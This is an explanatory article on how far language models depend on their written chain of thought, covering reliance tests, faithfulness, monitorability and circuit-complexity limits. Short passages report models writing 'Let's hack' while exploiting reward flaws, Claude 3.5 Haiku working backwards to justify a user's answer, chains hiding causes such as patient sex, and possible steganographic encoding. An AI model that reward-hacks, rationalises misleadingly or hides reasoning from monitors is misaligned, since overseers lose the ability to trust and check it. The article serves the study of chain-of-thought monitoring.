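# How strongly language models rely on their own chain of thought, and why this varies by task

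## What it means for an answer to depend on written reasoning

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer a question at once, or it can write out some working first. Researchers call this working the chain of thought, or "the chain" for short. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) traces the practice to 2022, when it began as a prompting trick. Models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning, or just a request to think step by step. OpenAI built the trick into training with o1 in 2024. Reasoning models like o1 learn to write a long chain before they answer, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach a good result. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this training mostly rewards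 the final answer and shapes the chain only indirectly, through its contribution to that answer.

A chain of thought reads like an explanation of how the model got its answer. Whether that explanation is accurate is a separate question from whether the answer depends on the chain, meaning that the answer would change if the chain were changed or removed. Dependence varies by task, and on some tasks the model gives the same answer whatever the chain contains.

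### From one token to the next

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It generates one token per forward pass, which is a single run through the network's layers from first to last. It then adds that token to the text and runs again, so a 300-token reply takes 300 forward passes.

Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes its two basic components: attention layers, which move information between token positions, and layers of artificial neurons, which process the information at each position. Information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones and from earlier layers to later ones. If the network computes a result in a late layer, later passes can use it only in layers beyond that one.

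A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. Korbak and colleagues explain that there is one way around this, which is for the network to output an intermediate result as a token that the next pass takes in at the first layer. For example, if a sum's intermediate result of 5 emerges only near the top of the network, few layers remain to use it. Once "5" is in the text, the next pass can use every layer for the next step. Written tokens therefore act as working memory, and a long enough calculation has to go through the text at some point.

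### Two routes to the same answer

When a language model writes its answer, it can attend to both the question and the chain of thought. Information from the question can therefore reach the answer directly, through the chain, or both. Nothing in an ordinary model's design forces it to go through the chain. A training method called *CASE* (2026) closes the direct route by blocking attention from the answer's tokens to the question's tokens.

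The same picture has a short formula, which *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) sets out. For a question q, a chain c and an answer a:

P(c, a | q) = P(c | q) × P(a | q, c)

Given a question q, the probability that a model writes chain c and then gives answer a is P(c | q) × P(a | q, c). The second factor is conditioned on the question as well as the chain, so the answer may or may not depend on the chain. At one extreme, P(a | q, c) is the same for every chain, and the chain has no effect on the answer. At the other, it depends only on the chain, and deleting the question before the model answers would not change it. Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between.

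*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model samples its reasoning before its answer, but that this order in time does not imply a causal order. The question can give rise to both the reasoning and the answer, just as a drop in air pressure can lower a barometer and precede a storm that the barometer did not cause.

Lindsey and colleagues traced an extreme case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The tracing showed that the model had worked backwards, getting 0.8 from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5.

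Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes after its answer is already determined. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call such an answer "pre-committed" in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. On most of their tasks, they could predict the answer before the model wrote the first word of its chain of thought. They did this with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

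Readers cannot tell from the finished text whether the model used the chain of thought to reach its answer, because a chain that produced the answer and one that merely preceded it can be identical. To find out, researchers have to replace the chain, keep the question the same, and see what answer the model gives. Language models are unusually well suited to this experiment because, apart from chance in sampling, the answer depends only on the text before it, so the edited chain is the only other difference between the two runs.

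### Reliance, and a small worked example

Reliance is how much the answer changes when the chain changes and the question stays fixed. If a is the answer the model gives after its own chain c, and c′ is an altered chain, then

reliance = P(a | q, c) − P(a | q, c′)

averaged over many questions. The value depends on what sort of alteration c′ is. An experimenter can delete the chain, cut it short, fill it with meaningless text or plant an error in it, and these need not give the same result.

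Suppose two models are given the problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and both write "B = 2 + 3 = 5, A = 1 + 5" and then answer 6. Their chains are identical, so a reader can't tell from them whether either model relies on what it wrote. An experimenter then changes the chain to "B = 2 + 3 = 7, A = 1 + 7" and has each model answer again. The first model had no value for A until it wrote the steps, and it now answers 8. The second had already computed 6 while processing the question, and it answers 6 again. Reliance is the drop in the probability of answering 6. If that probability falls from 0.99 to 0.02 for the first model and from 0.99 to 0.96 for the second (invented figures), their reliance is 0.97 and 0.03.

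Both kinds of computation occur. The problem comes from *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine openly available models on problems of this form. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, probes recovered the value of A at most 18% of the time before the chain began, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits, and at least 97% of the time once it was under way. Overwriting the activations at the chain's tokens changed the final answer, but overwriting those at the question's tokens did not. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27 without writing any intermediate steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that it used 9 as an intermediate step inside the forward pass.

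Those are different problems as well as different models. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares two models on the same sums. With their own written steps, GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 added nine-digit numbers with 99.8% and 99.6% accuracy. When random content replaced those steps, GPT-4 still got 99.4% right, but DeepSeek-R1 got only 27.8%. GPT-4 does not always ignore its steps, since the same replacement lowered its accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 81.6% to 4.0%.

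*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) tests both routes using causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits the total effect of a cause into a direct part and a part that passes through something in between. The experiment pairs a question, such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", with a variant that replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and collects a chain for each. Keeping the original question and inserting the variant's chain measures the indirect effect, which is a form of reliance. Keeping the original chain and changing the question measures the direct effect. On school arithmetic problems, ChatGPT lost 56 points of accuracy from the swapped chain and 1 point from the swapped question. GPT-4 lost 21 points from the swapped chain and 30 from the swapped question, so more of its accuracy depended on the direct route.

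In all such measurements, a changed answer shows that something in the chain mattered, but not necessarily the steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) hypothesizes that a model given a completed chain mostly takes its answer from an explicit statement such as "the answer is X", regardless of the intermediate steps. The altered chain in the example above stops before it states a value for A, so at least the model could not have copied its answer from such a statement.

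### Need, faithfulness and monitorability

A model needs a chain of thought if it cannot reach the answer without one. The drop in accuracy when the chain is removed measures how much the model needs it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition, under which a chain is necessary for an answer if the model would give that answer less than 1% of the time without it.

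Need and reliance are easy to confuse, as the DeepSeek-R1 result shows. Fu and colleagues replaced only the model's visible steps and kept the long "thinking" passage before them, which very likely already contained the correct sum. The model still gave a wrong answer, which shows that it relied strongly on the visible steps but not that it needed them.

Cox and colleagues offer a clearer example, from a task that asks whether a sentence about a historical event contains an anachronism. Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized Google model, scored 87.4% without a chain and 87.8% with one, so it hardly needed the chain. Yet when the experimenters substituted a misleading chain on questions it had answered correctly, more than half of its answers flipped. Jia and Mu (2026) make the same distinction in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, between a model needing its chain and a wrong chain constraining what comes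 next. Models also write chains they don't need, because of what Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud.

Reliance is the effect of the chain of thought on the answer, while faithfulness is whether the chain accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Either can occur without the other, and Jia and Mu claim only that their tests measure reliance.

A chain of thought can be necessary for an answer and still omit one of the answer's causes. Bürger and colleagues had a model choose among several diagnoses for thyroid patients, based on age, sex and laboratory values. They kept only cases in which the chain was necessary by their 1% rule, then compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without a given attribute in the record. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, but the chains almost never mentioned its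 influence.

A chain of thought that omits a cause of the answer may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue for this distinction because any short text about a large computation must leave things out. In their experiments, hints that a chain never mentioned could still affect the answer through that chain. The distinction seems right, though it does not help a reader who wants to know the missing cause.

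Conversely, a chain of thought can be accurate without affecting the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it immediately answered "Austin". Inside the forward pass, they found a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer became "Sacramento". Suppose the model had first written that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Deleting those words would presumably not change the answer, but they would still describe steps the network took, though they would omit a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin that the tracing also found. For this reason, Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, but see no strong reason to expect it to be.

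*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that a model answered the same way with and without writing a chain of thought. The internal concepts active in the two cases overlapped a good deal, and removing the shared ones made the answer given without a chain less probable. Some concepts that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written text.

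Monitorability is how well an observer, either a person or another model, can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour, here from its chain. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats it as distinct from faithfulness, and it is in one way less demanding. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting flaws in their reward have written "Let's hack" in their chains. A line like that is enough to catch the cheating, even if the rest of the chain misdescribes how the model did it. But monitorability depends on the property being checked. The thyroid chains might serve well for checking which laboratory values the model used, but they would be close to useless for checking whether sex played a part.

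### The usual test questions

Experiments on reliance draw many of their questions from the same few public collections, known as benchmarks:

- MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from the sciences to the humanities.
- GSM8K: school arithmetic in the form of short word problems.
- MATH-500: 500 problems from mathematics competitions.
- AIME: problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder competition for secondary-school students.
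- GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.
- BIG-Bench Hard: a mixed set of reasoning tasks, among them multistep arithmetic, object counting and the recognition of sarcasm.

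## The 2023 tests and what they found on eight tasks

The evidence that reliance varies by task goes back to July 2023, when Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, gave one model the same tests on eight sets of questions. The model's answers depended heavily on its chain of thought for some sets, but were almost the same with or without it for others. Researchers still use these tests. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trains models to score higher on them, and finds that improving a model's score on one test does not reliably improve its scores on the others.

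The model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Anthropic had fine-tuned it as a helpful assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgements of the model's replies. It predates reasoning models and wrote only a few sentences before answering. Outsiders had no access to it, so *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) ran the eight tasks on other models, such as Llama 2. The figures below therefore describe a single obsolete model, though the methods and the rough order of the tasks have held up better.

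Lanham and colleagues present their results as measurements of faithfulness, though they did not intend any one test to prove a chain of thought faithful. Each test checks for one way a chain could be unfaithful, so passing it shows only that the chain did not fail in that way. The results directly measure how much the model relies on its chain of thought.

### The questions and the chains

Lanham and colleagues chose eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected written reasoning to help. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, sampled with enough randomness that they differed. The chains averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six. Each sentence counted as one step.

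One question from AQuA, a collection of algebra problems, is about an invented people called the Huhulians. Of all Huhulians, 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians own at least four? The options are (A) 0.084%, (B) 24%, (C) 4.67%, (D) 7.2% and (E) 15.6%. The model restated the two percentages, multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and chose option D. In a new user message, the experimenters then asked for the single most likely answer, and they recorded the probability the model gave each letter.

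Jia and Mu object that asking for the answer in a separate message lets a model work it out again from the question. If the 2023 model did this, its measured reliance on its chain of thought was lower than it would have been if the model had been made to continue directly from the altered text.

### Early answering and the area over the curve

In early answering, the experimenters cut the chain off at each sentence boundary and ask for the answer. The television chain has four sentences, so the model answers five times, after seeing zero, one, two, three and four sentences. The experimenters check whether each answer matches the one the model gave after the complete chain. If the answer already matches after zero or one sentence, the rest of the chain did not change it, which is what post-hoc reasoning would look like.

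Only the cuts made before the third sentence of the television chain test whether the model could answer without the calculation. The third sentence contains the result, 7.2%, and the fourth only names the letter, so a model that has seen the first three can find the answer in the list of options.

Plotting the same-answer rate against the share of the chain that the model saw gives a curve that ends at 100%, because the complete chain always matches itself. Lanham and colleagues summarise the curve by the area over the curve (AOC), the area between it and a horizontal line at 100%. If s(t) is the same-answer rate, as a fraction, when the model sees a share t of the chain, then

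AOC = ∫₀¹ (1 − s(t)) dt

An AOC of 0 means that no cut changed the answer. A higher value means that the model needed more of the chain to reach its final answer. In the formula for reliance, 1 − s(t) is the reliance for one cut, and the AOC is the average over all cuts.

The experimenters know the curve only at the sentence boundaries, so they have to approximate the area. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a companion paper from the same group, do this with a trapezoidal sum, which joins neighbouring points by straight lines. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that four-sentence chains give these rates:

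| Sentences seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full chain | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Distance below 100% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

The averages of neighbouring distances are 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each covers a quarter of the chain, so

AOC = (0.55 + 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.35

To get a task's overall AOC, Lanham and colleagues calculate the AOC separately for each chain length, then average the results, weighting each length by the number of chains that had it.

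In practice, scores do not reach 1 because some answers match by luck. If a model guessed blindly among five options until the last of four sentences, its guesses would still match its final answer 20% of the time, and it would score 0.70 by the same calculation.

### Inserting a mistake

The other test for post-hoc reasoning leaves the length of the chain alone and corrupts its content. It has four steps:

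1. Pick one sentence of the chain.
2. Have a language model rewrite that sentence with at least one mistake in it.
3. Delete everything after the mistaken sentence, and let the original model continue the chain from there.
4. Ask for the final answer and compare it with the original one.

A model that had not been fine-tuned on human feedback generated the mistakes, using a few examples as a guide. One example changed a sentence saying that pro bono work is voluntary and unpaid so that it said the work is legally required. Lanham and colleagues judged that this method produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time.

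In the television problem, the inserted sentence gave the share of owners with four or more sets as 20% instead of 24%. The model continued from there, calculated 20% of 30%, and got 6%, which was not one of the options. It then chose C, 4.67%, where it had earlier chosen D, the correct 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues give this as an example of the model picking the option closest to its result, but 6 is slightly closer to 7.2 than to 4.67, so a model that followed that rule would have chosen the right answer by accident. Either way, the model calculated with the wrong percentage, although the right one was still in the question.

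The same-answer rate for this test depends on where in the chain the mistake falls, and the AOC averages over those positions. This AOC is a little harder to interpret than the one for early answering. When the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the mistake or corrected it while continuing, so Jia and Mu count these outcomes separately. When the answer changes, the mistake may not be the cause, because the model writes the rest of the chain afresh, and two fresh chains for the same question sometimes end in different answers.

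### Results by task

The table gives both AOC values for each task and the model's accuracy without and with a chain of thought. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Task | Questions | AOC, early answering | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% | +15.3 |
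| LogiQA | Logic questions from China's civil service examination | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% | +1.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% | +2.7 |
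| ARC Challenge | School science, harder set | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy | School science, easier set | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% | +0.8 |

How often the chain changed the model's answer varied widely, from more than 60% of the time on AQuA to less than 10% on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets. AQuA's 0.44 is also high relative to the 0.70 of a blind guesser. On AQuA, the answer seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences of the chain, where a chain like the television example states its result and its letter.

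The two tests rank the tasks in nearly the same order. Only MMLU and HellaSwag change places, and their early answering scores are almost equal. This agreement is some evidence that neither ranking merely reflects how the experimenters altered the chain. Scores on the mistakes test are higher on every task, by 0.05 to 0.11. Part of this gap presumably arises because freshly written chains don't always lead to the same answer, which would raise the score even on a task where the model ignored every mistake.

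Researchers have repeated some of these tasks with other models and found a similar pattern. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran early answering on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and got 0.64 on AQuA, 0.40 on LogiQA and 0.30 on TruthfulQA. They tracked the probability of the final answer rather than whether the answer matched, so their figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, but the tasks fall in the same order. With Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B, they got 0.63 on AQuA and 0.23 on TruthfulQA.

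Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a close relative of the 2023 model on four tasks, two of which, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, also appear in the table. Averaged over all four, an inserted mistake changed 9.6% of the answers, and early answering gave the equivalent of an AOC of 0.11. Both figures are consistent with the lower half of the table. The other two tasks, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, consist of multi-step questions, and the researchers chose them because they suit step-by-step reasoning. Evidently, a task can seem to need a chain of thought without making a model depend on one very much. Jia and Mu also found large differences between tasks in their 2026 experiments on three small, newer models.

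### Why reliance did not follow the gain in accuracy

The model did not always rely more on its chain on tasks where the chain helped more. AQuA had by far the largest gain in accuracy and the highest reliance. But LogiQA ranked second on both tests, even though the chain added only one point of accuracy there. On HellaSwag the chain lowered accuracy by almost 5 points, yet the task's AOC was higher than that of four tasks on which the chain helped.

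Lanham and colleagues concluded that reliance had little correlation with the gain. The correlation between the gain and the early-answering AOC, calculated from the table for all eight tasks, is 0.72, but this is due entirely to AQuA, the one extreme case. Without AQuA the correlation is −0.10, so their conclusion holds for the other seven tasks.

Accuracy gains and reliance differ mostly because they count different things. The gain in accuracy is the number of answers a chain corrects minus the number it spoils, while reliance counts every answer it changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chain changes 30 answers out of 100. Ten go from wrong to right, nine go from right to wrong, and eleven go from one wrong option to another. Accuracy rises by only one point, although the chain changed nearly a third of the answers. Something like this probably happened on LogiQA. On HellaSwag,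 the chain must have turned at least 5 right answers in every 100 into wrong ones, and these changes count toward reliance just as corrections do.

High accuracy also limits how much reliance there can be. On ARC Easy the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a chain. It was therefore right both ways on at least 92% of the questions. Since each question has one right option, removing the whole chain could change at most 8% of the answers, so low reliance was close to guaranteed. By the same arithmetic, up to 34% of answers could have changed on OpenBookQA, but under 10% did, so the limit explains the bottom row of the table better than the rows above it.

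### Two explanations for AQuA and LogiQA

Models relied on their chain of thought much more on AQuA and LogiQA than on the other tasks, and Lanham and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is limited ability, since a model that cannot do the task without a chain has no answer of its own and so uses the one the chain leads to. The second is that both tasks involve logical reasoning, which may make it clearer that the answer should follow from the steps. If a chain calculates 7.2%, for example, only one of the five options fits, whereas a few true sentences about light and sound can leave several options open.

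The table favours the explanation that models rely on the chain when their ability to do the task without it is limited. The early-answering AOC falls almost steadily as accuracy without a chain rises, with a correlation of −0.94 (−0.95 without AQuA). Only TruthfulQA is clearly out of line, with lower reliance than its 59% accuracy would suggest. The researchers also tested models of different sizes and found that reliance on a given task changed with the model. This supports the same explanation, because reliance should have stayed the same if only the task's logical form mattered.

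That evidence does not rule out the other explanation, because logical form could still add to reliance without being its only cause. Eight tasks are also too few to separate the effect of logical form from that of difficulty, since the tasks that Lanham and colleagues single out as logical are also the ones on which the model did worst without a chain of thought. A fair test would need logic problems that are easy for the model, or factual questions that are hard for it.

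### Rewording the chain

Early answering and inserted mistakes show whether a model uses its chain, but not whether it uses the meaning a human would take from the text. A model could in principle hide information in its choice of words or punctuation and use it later, which researchers call encoded reasoning, or steganography. The answer would then depend on the chain even though the visible reasoning was misleading.

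To test whether the model's answer depended on the exact wording of its chain of thought, Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the opening sentences of each chain while keeping the same information. The rewording model did not see the question, so it could not add reasoning that would lead to the right answer. The original model then continued the chain from the reworded opening and answered. The researchers did not reword the end of the chain, where the model nearly always states its answer, because a faithful rewording would keep that answer and the model would simply repeat it.

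On almost all tasks, accuracy hardly changed however many sentences the researchers reworded. It should have fallen if the benefit depended on the exact wording. The researchers also measured how often the final answer stayed the same as they reworded more of the chain. This rate mostly rose smoothly, with a slight flattening in the early part of six-sentence chains on AQuA and LogiQA. If rewording had destroyed information encoded in the wording, the rate should have been flat or falling, since the model would have had to rebuild what it had lost.

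This rules out wording as an important source of the gain in accuracy, but the evidence is stronger on some tasks than on others. Rewording can only remove a benefit that the chain provided. On ARC Easy the chain added less than one point, so unchanged accuracy there means very little. AQuA is a much better test because the chain added 15 points. Rewording would not remove a code carried by the content, such as the model's choice of which facts to mention, because a good paraphrase preserves the content. In a companion test that replaced the chain with rows of dots, the extra text alone did not raise accuracy.

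Later work repeated the rewording test on models that write much longer chains. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* took 10,000 correct mathematics chains from an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another model paraphrase them. The experimenters then trained one copy of the underlying base model to write chains like the originals and another to write chains like the paraphrases. The two copies scored almost the same on competition mathematics. A copy trained on chains paraphrased in separate chunks scored slightly worse, possibly because the resulting style was less consistent.

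Critics of that experiment pointed out that a regular enough paraphrase could preserve a code hidden in the text. For example, if a model always wrote an equation after a numbered list, and the paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted one, the pattern would survive in a new form. The author replied that the paraphrases varied at random and also made the style more uniform, which should break many such patterns. By a rough estimate, encoding could account for at most 7 points of accuracy, while accuracy with and without a chain of thought differed by more than 50 points. Anthropic similarly found that Claude Opus 4.6 did no worse on mathematics problems when a paraphrase replaced its written reasoning.

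### The missing ground truth

Lanham and colleagues say their key limitation is that they had no separate way to find out how the model really reached its answers. A high AOC therefore shows that the text influenced the answer, but not whether the text describes the model's process correctly. They also could not be sure that they had thought of every way a chain might be unfaithful, and they had no principled way to decide how much weight to give each test. Radhakrishnan and colleagues state the same limitation and suggest that tools for examining a model's internal computations might one day change their conclusions. Such tools have since been partly developed, but Jia and Mu note that tracing a model's computations still takes a great deal of labour and covers only individual examples, so it cannot yet provide this check for eight whole tasks.

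The other limitation is that every model that answered questions in the 2023 experiments had been fine-tuned on human feedback. A model that has had only its initial training has learned just to continue text plausibly. Lanham and colleagues suspected that such a model would follow its own chain of thought more closely, including any mistakes, because a plausible continuation of a wrong step is usually a wrong answer.

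## Why some tasks cannot be solved without written steps

In the 2023 tests, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 15 points on algebra problems and by less than 5 on each of the other seven tasks. Sprague, Yin and colleagues found a similar divide across the research literature in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024). Of the 4,642 papers they reviewed from three 2024 conferences, 110 compared accuracy with and without a chain, providing 1,218 comparisons. Chains added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain and 56.1% without one.

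Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. The models were from 2024 and were prompted to reason, so the sizes of the gains are out of date for reasoning models.

The researchers split arithmetic and logic problems into two stages to see which one needed the chain of thought. Planning turns the question into something formal, such as a short Python program, and execution carries out the plan. Models that wrote a plan and then answered immediately often missed most of the gain from chain of thought. Writing out the execution step by step recovered it, and running the plan on a computer usually did better still. The chain therefore helped mainly with carrying out steps and tracking their results, partly because only a limited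 number of dependent steps fit into one forward pass.

### The depth of one forward pass

Theorists study this limit by comparing a forward pass to a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates (AND, OR and NOT) that turns input bits into output bits. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another.

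A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth. A longer question gives each layer more positions to process, which makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

In the three classes of circuit that matter here, the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

| Class | Gates | Depth | What it can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, each reading any number of inputs | Fixed | Adding two numbers, but not deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s |
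| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Fixed | Counting, adding a list of numbers, multiplying, dividing, sorting |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, each reading at most two inputs | Grows with the logarithm of the input length | All of the above, and evaluating nested logical formulas |

TC0 circuits have fixed depth, but they can count in a single step using majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Most theorists believe that NC1 contains problems TC0 circuits cannot solve, though nobody has proved it.

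William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a forward pass stays within TC0 if the number of bits used to store each value grows only logarithmically with input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that if the number of bits is fixed, a forward pass stays within the weaker class AC0. The exact limit also depends on other modelling choices, including the type of attention and the number of layers (*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, 2026).

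Writing out steps removes the limit, because a chain of T tokens puts T forward passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (in a second paper) and Li and colleagues each proved in 2024 that this lets transformers solve problems that no single pass can solve. Li and colleagues showed that T written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly, the model can write down the output of one gate at each step.

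These results concern what some transformer could do with a suitable chain. They don't establish what a particular trained model can do when its chain is removed, which we need to know to judge how much it relies on the chain.

### Rearranging five objects

Put five objects in a row, ABCDE, and define two moves. Move P takes the first object and puts it in third place, so ABCDE becomes BCADE. Move Q takes the third object and puts it last, so ABCDE becomes ABDEC. The task is to apply a list of moves in order and give the final row. For the list P, Q, P, Q, a chain can record the row after every move:

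| Move | Row after the move |
|---|---|
| Start | ABCDE |
| P | BCADE |
| Q | BCDEA |
| P | CDBEA |
| Q | CDEAB |

Each line depends only on the line above it and the next move, so the model can easily produce it in one forward pass. The order of the moves matters. P then Q gives BCDEA, but Q then P gives BDAEC.

A network that has to answer without written steps can do better than one move per layer by combining moves in pairs. P followed by Q sends the first object to the back of the row. Doing that twice turns ABCDE into CDEAB, so the network reaches the right answer in two rounds of combining instead of four separate steps. Eight moves take three rounds, and 1,024 moves take ten. An NC1 circuit would work this way. The number of rounds grows slowly as moves are added, while the number of layers stays the same.

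Some tasks of this kind have a shortcut. Suppose the moves each turn a clock's minute hand forward by some number of minutes. Their order doesn't matter, so a circuit can add up all the turns and take the remainder after dividing by 60. This takes the same number of steps however long the list is.

Mathematicians call a set of moves like these a group, because any two moves combine into another move in the set and every move can be undone. Finding the combined effect of a list of moves is called the group's word problem.

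### The ceiling of a task

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, use the circuit comparison to bound what a trained model can do without its chain. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it, where "shallow" means within TC0. For questions x of length n with correct answers y(x),

ceiling = the highest value of P(C(x) = y(x)) over all circuits C with depth at most d and size at most nˢ

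The constants d and s have to stay fixed as n grows. Otherwise the definition would be useless, because a large enough circuit could store a table of all the answers for any one input length.

He and colleagues then grade tasks by how far a shallow circuit falls short of solving them. Each degree in this table is stricter than the one above it, and the examples for the last three assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, which is believed but unproved.

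| Degree | What a shallow circuit can do on long inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not serial | Answer every question correctly | Turning the clock hand |
| Inherently serial | Not answer every question, though it may answer nearly all | Even rearrangements of five objects, when almost every list has at most three moves that change anything |
| Average-case serial | Fail on at least some fixed share of questions | All 120 rearrangements of five objects, in random lists |
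| Maximally serial | No better than guessing | The 60 even rearrangements of five objects, in random lists |

The term "inherently serial" comes from Li and colleagues. A model can still do very well on an inherently serial task without a chain of thought. In the table's example, a circuit can pick out the three moves that matter, look up their combined effect and be right almost every time. Whether a model needs a chain in practice therefore depends on which questions come up as well as on the rule that defines the task.

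### Why A5 is the hardest case

Any rearrangement of five objects can be made by a series of swaps. The 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps are called even, and together they form the group A5. Moves P and Q both belong to it, since each takes two swaps.

A circuit can take a partial shortcut on S5, the full set of 120 rearrangements, by counting the odd moves in the list. The count shows whether the final arrangement is even or odd, which rules out half the candidates and raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60. Counting doesn't help with A5, because every move in A5 is even.

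A5 also has no feature that can be tracked on its own, the way you can track whether the clock's total is odd or even while ignoring everything else about it. Mathematicians call such a group simple. David Barrington showed in 1989 that the word problem of A5 is as hard as anything in NC1. If shallow circuits could solve it for every length, TC0 and NC1 would therefore be equal.

That alone would allow a circuit to be right most of the time. Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola closed this gap in 2013, and He and colleagues give a proof of their own based on disguising the question. Take any list of moves g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, pick random moves h₀, h₁, …, hₙ, and replace each gᵢ with

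hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ

where h⁻¹ undoes h. When the new moves are combined, each hᵢ in the middle meets its own inverse and cancels. Only h₀⁻¹ at the start and hₙ at the end remain, and both are easy to remove. The disguised list is completely random, yet its answer gives away the answer to the original.

Suppose a shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists. Many copies of it could run in parallel on different randomized versions of the same list, which would add width but hardly any depth. The pattern of their outputs would then reveal the correct answer for every list, which Barrington's result rules out if TC0 and NC1 differ. Under that assumption, a shallow circuit's accuracy on long random lists of A5 elements is at most 1 in 60, or about 1.7%.

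*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses the same assumption to show that, as with rearrangements, the network cannot solve another task without written steps. The input describes two separate chains of linked items, and the network has to name the last item of the chain that contains a given starting point.

He and colleagues listed the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ as open in September 2026. Widely held conjectures about computation sometimes turn out to be false. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from October 2026, announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, the results about A5 would no longer hold. A parallel result for networks with fixed precision would still hold, because mathematicians have proved that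 AC0 circuits do barely better than guessing when deciding whether a long random string has an odd number of 1s.

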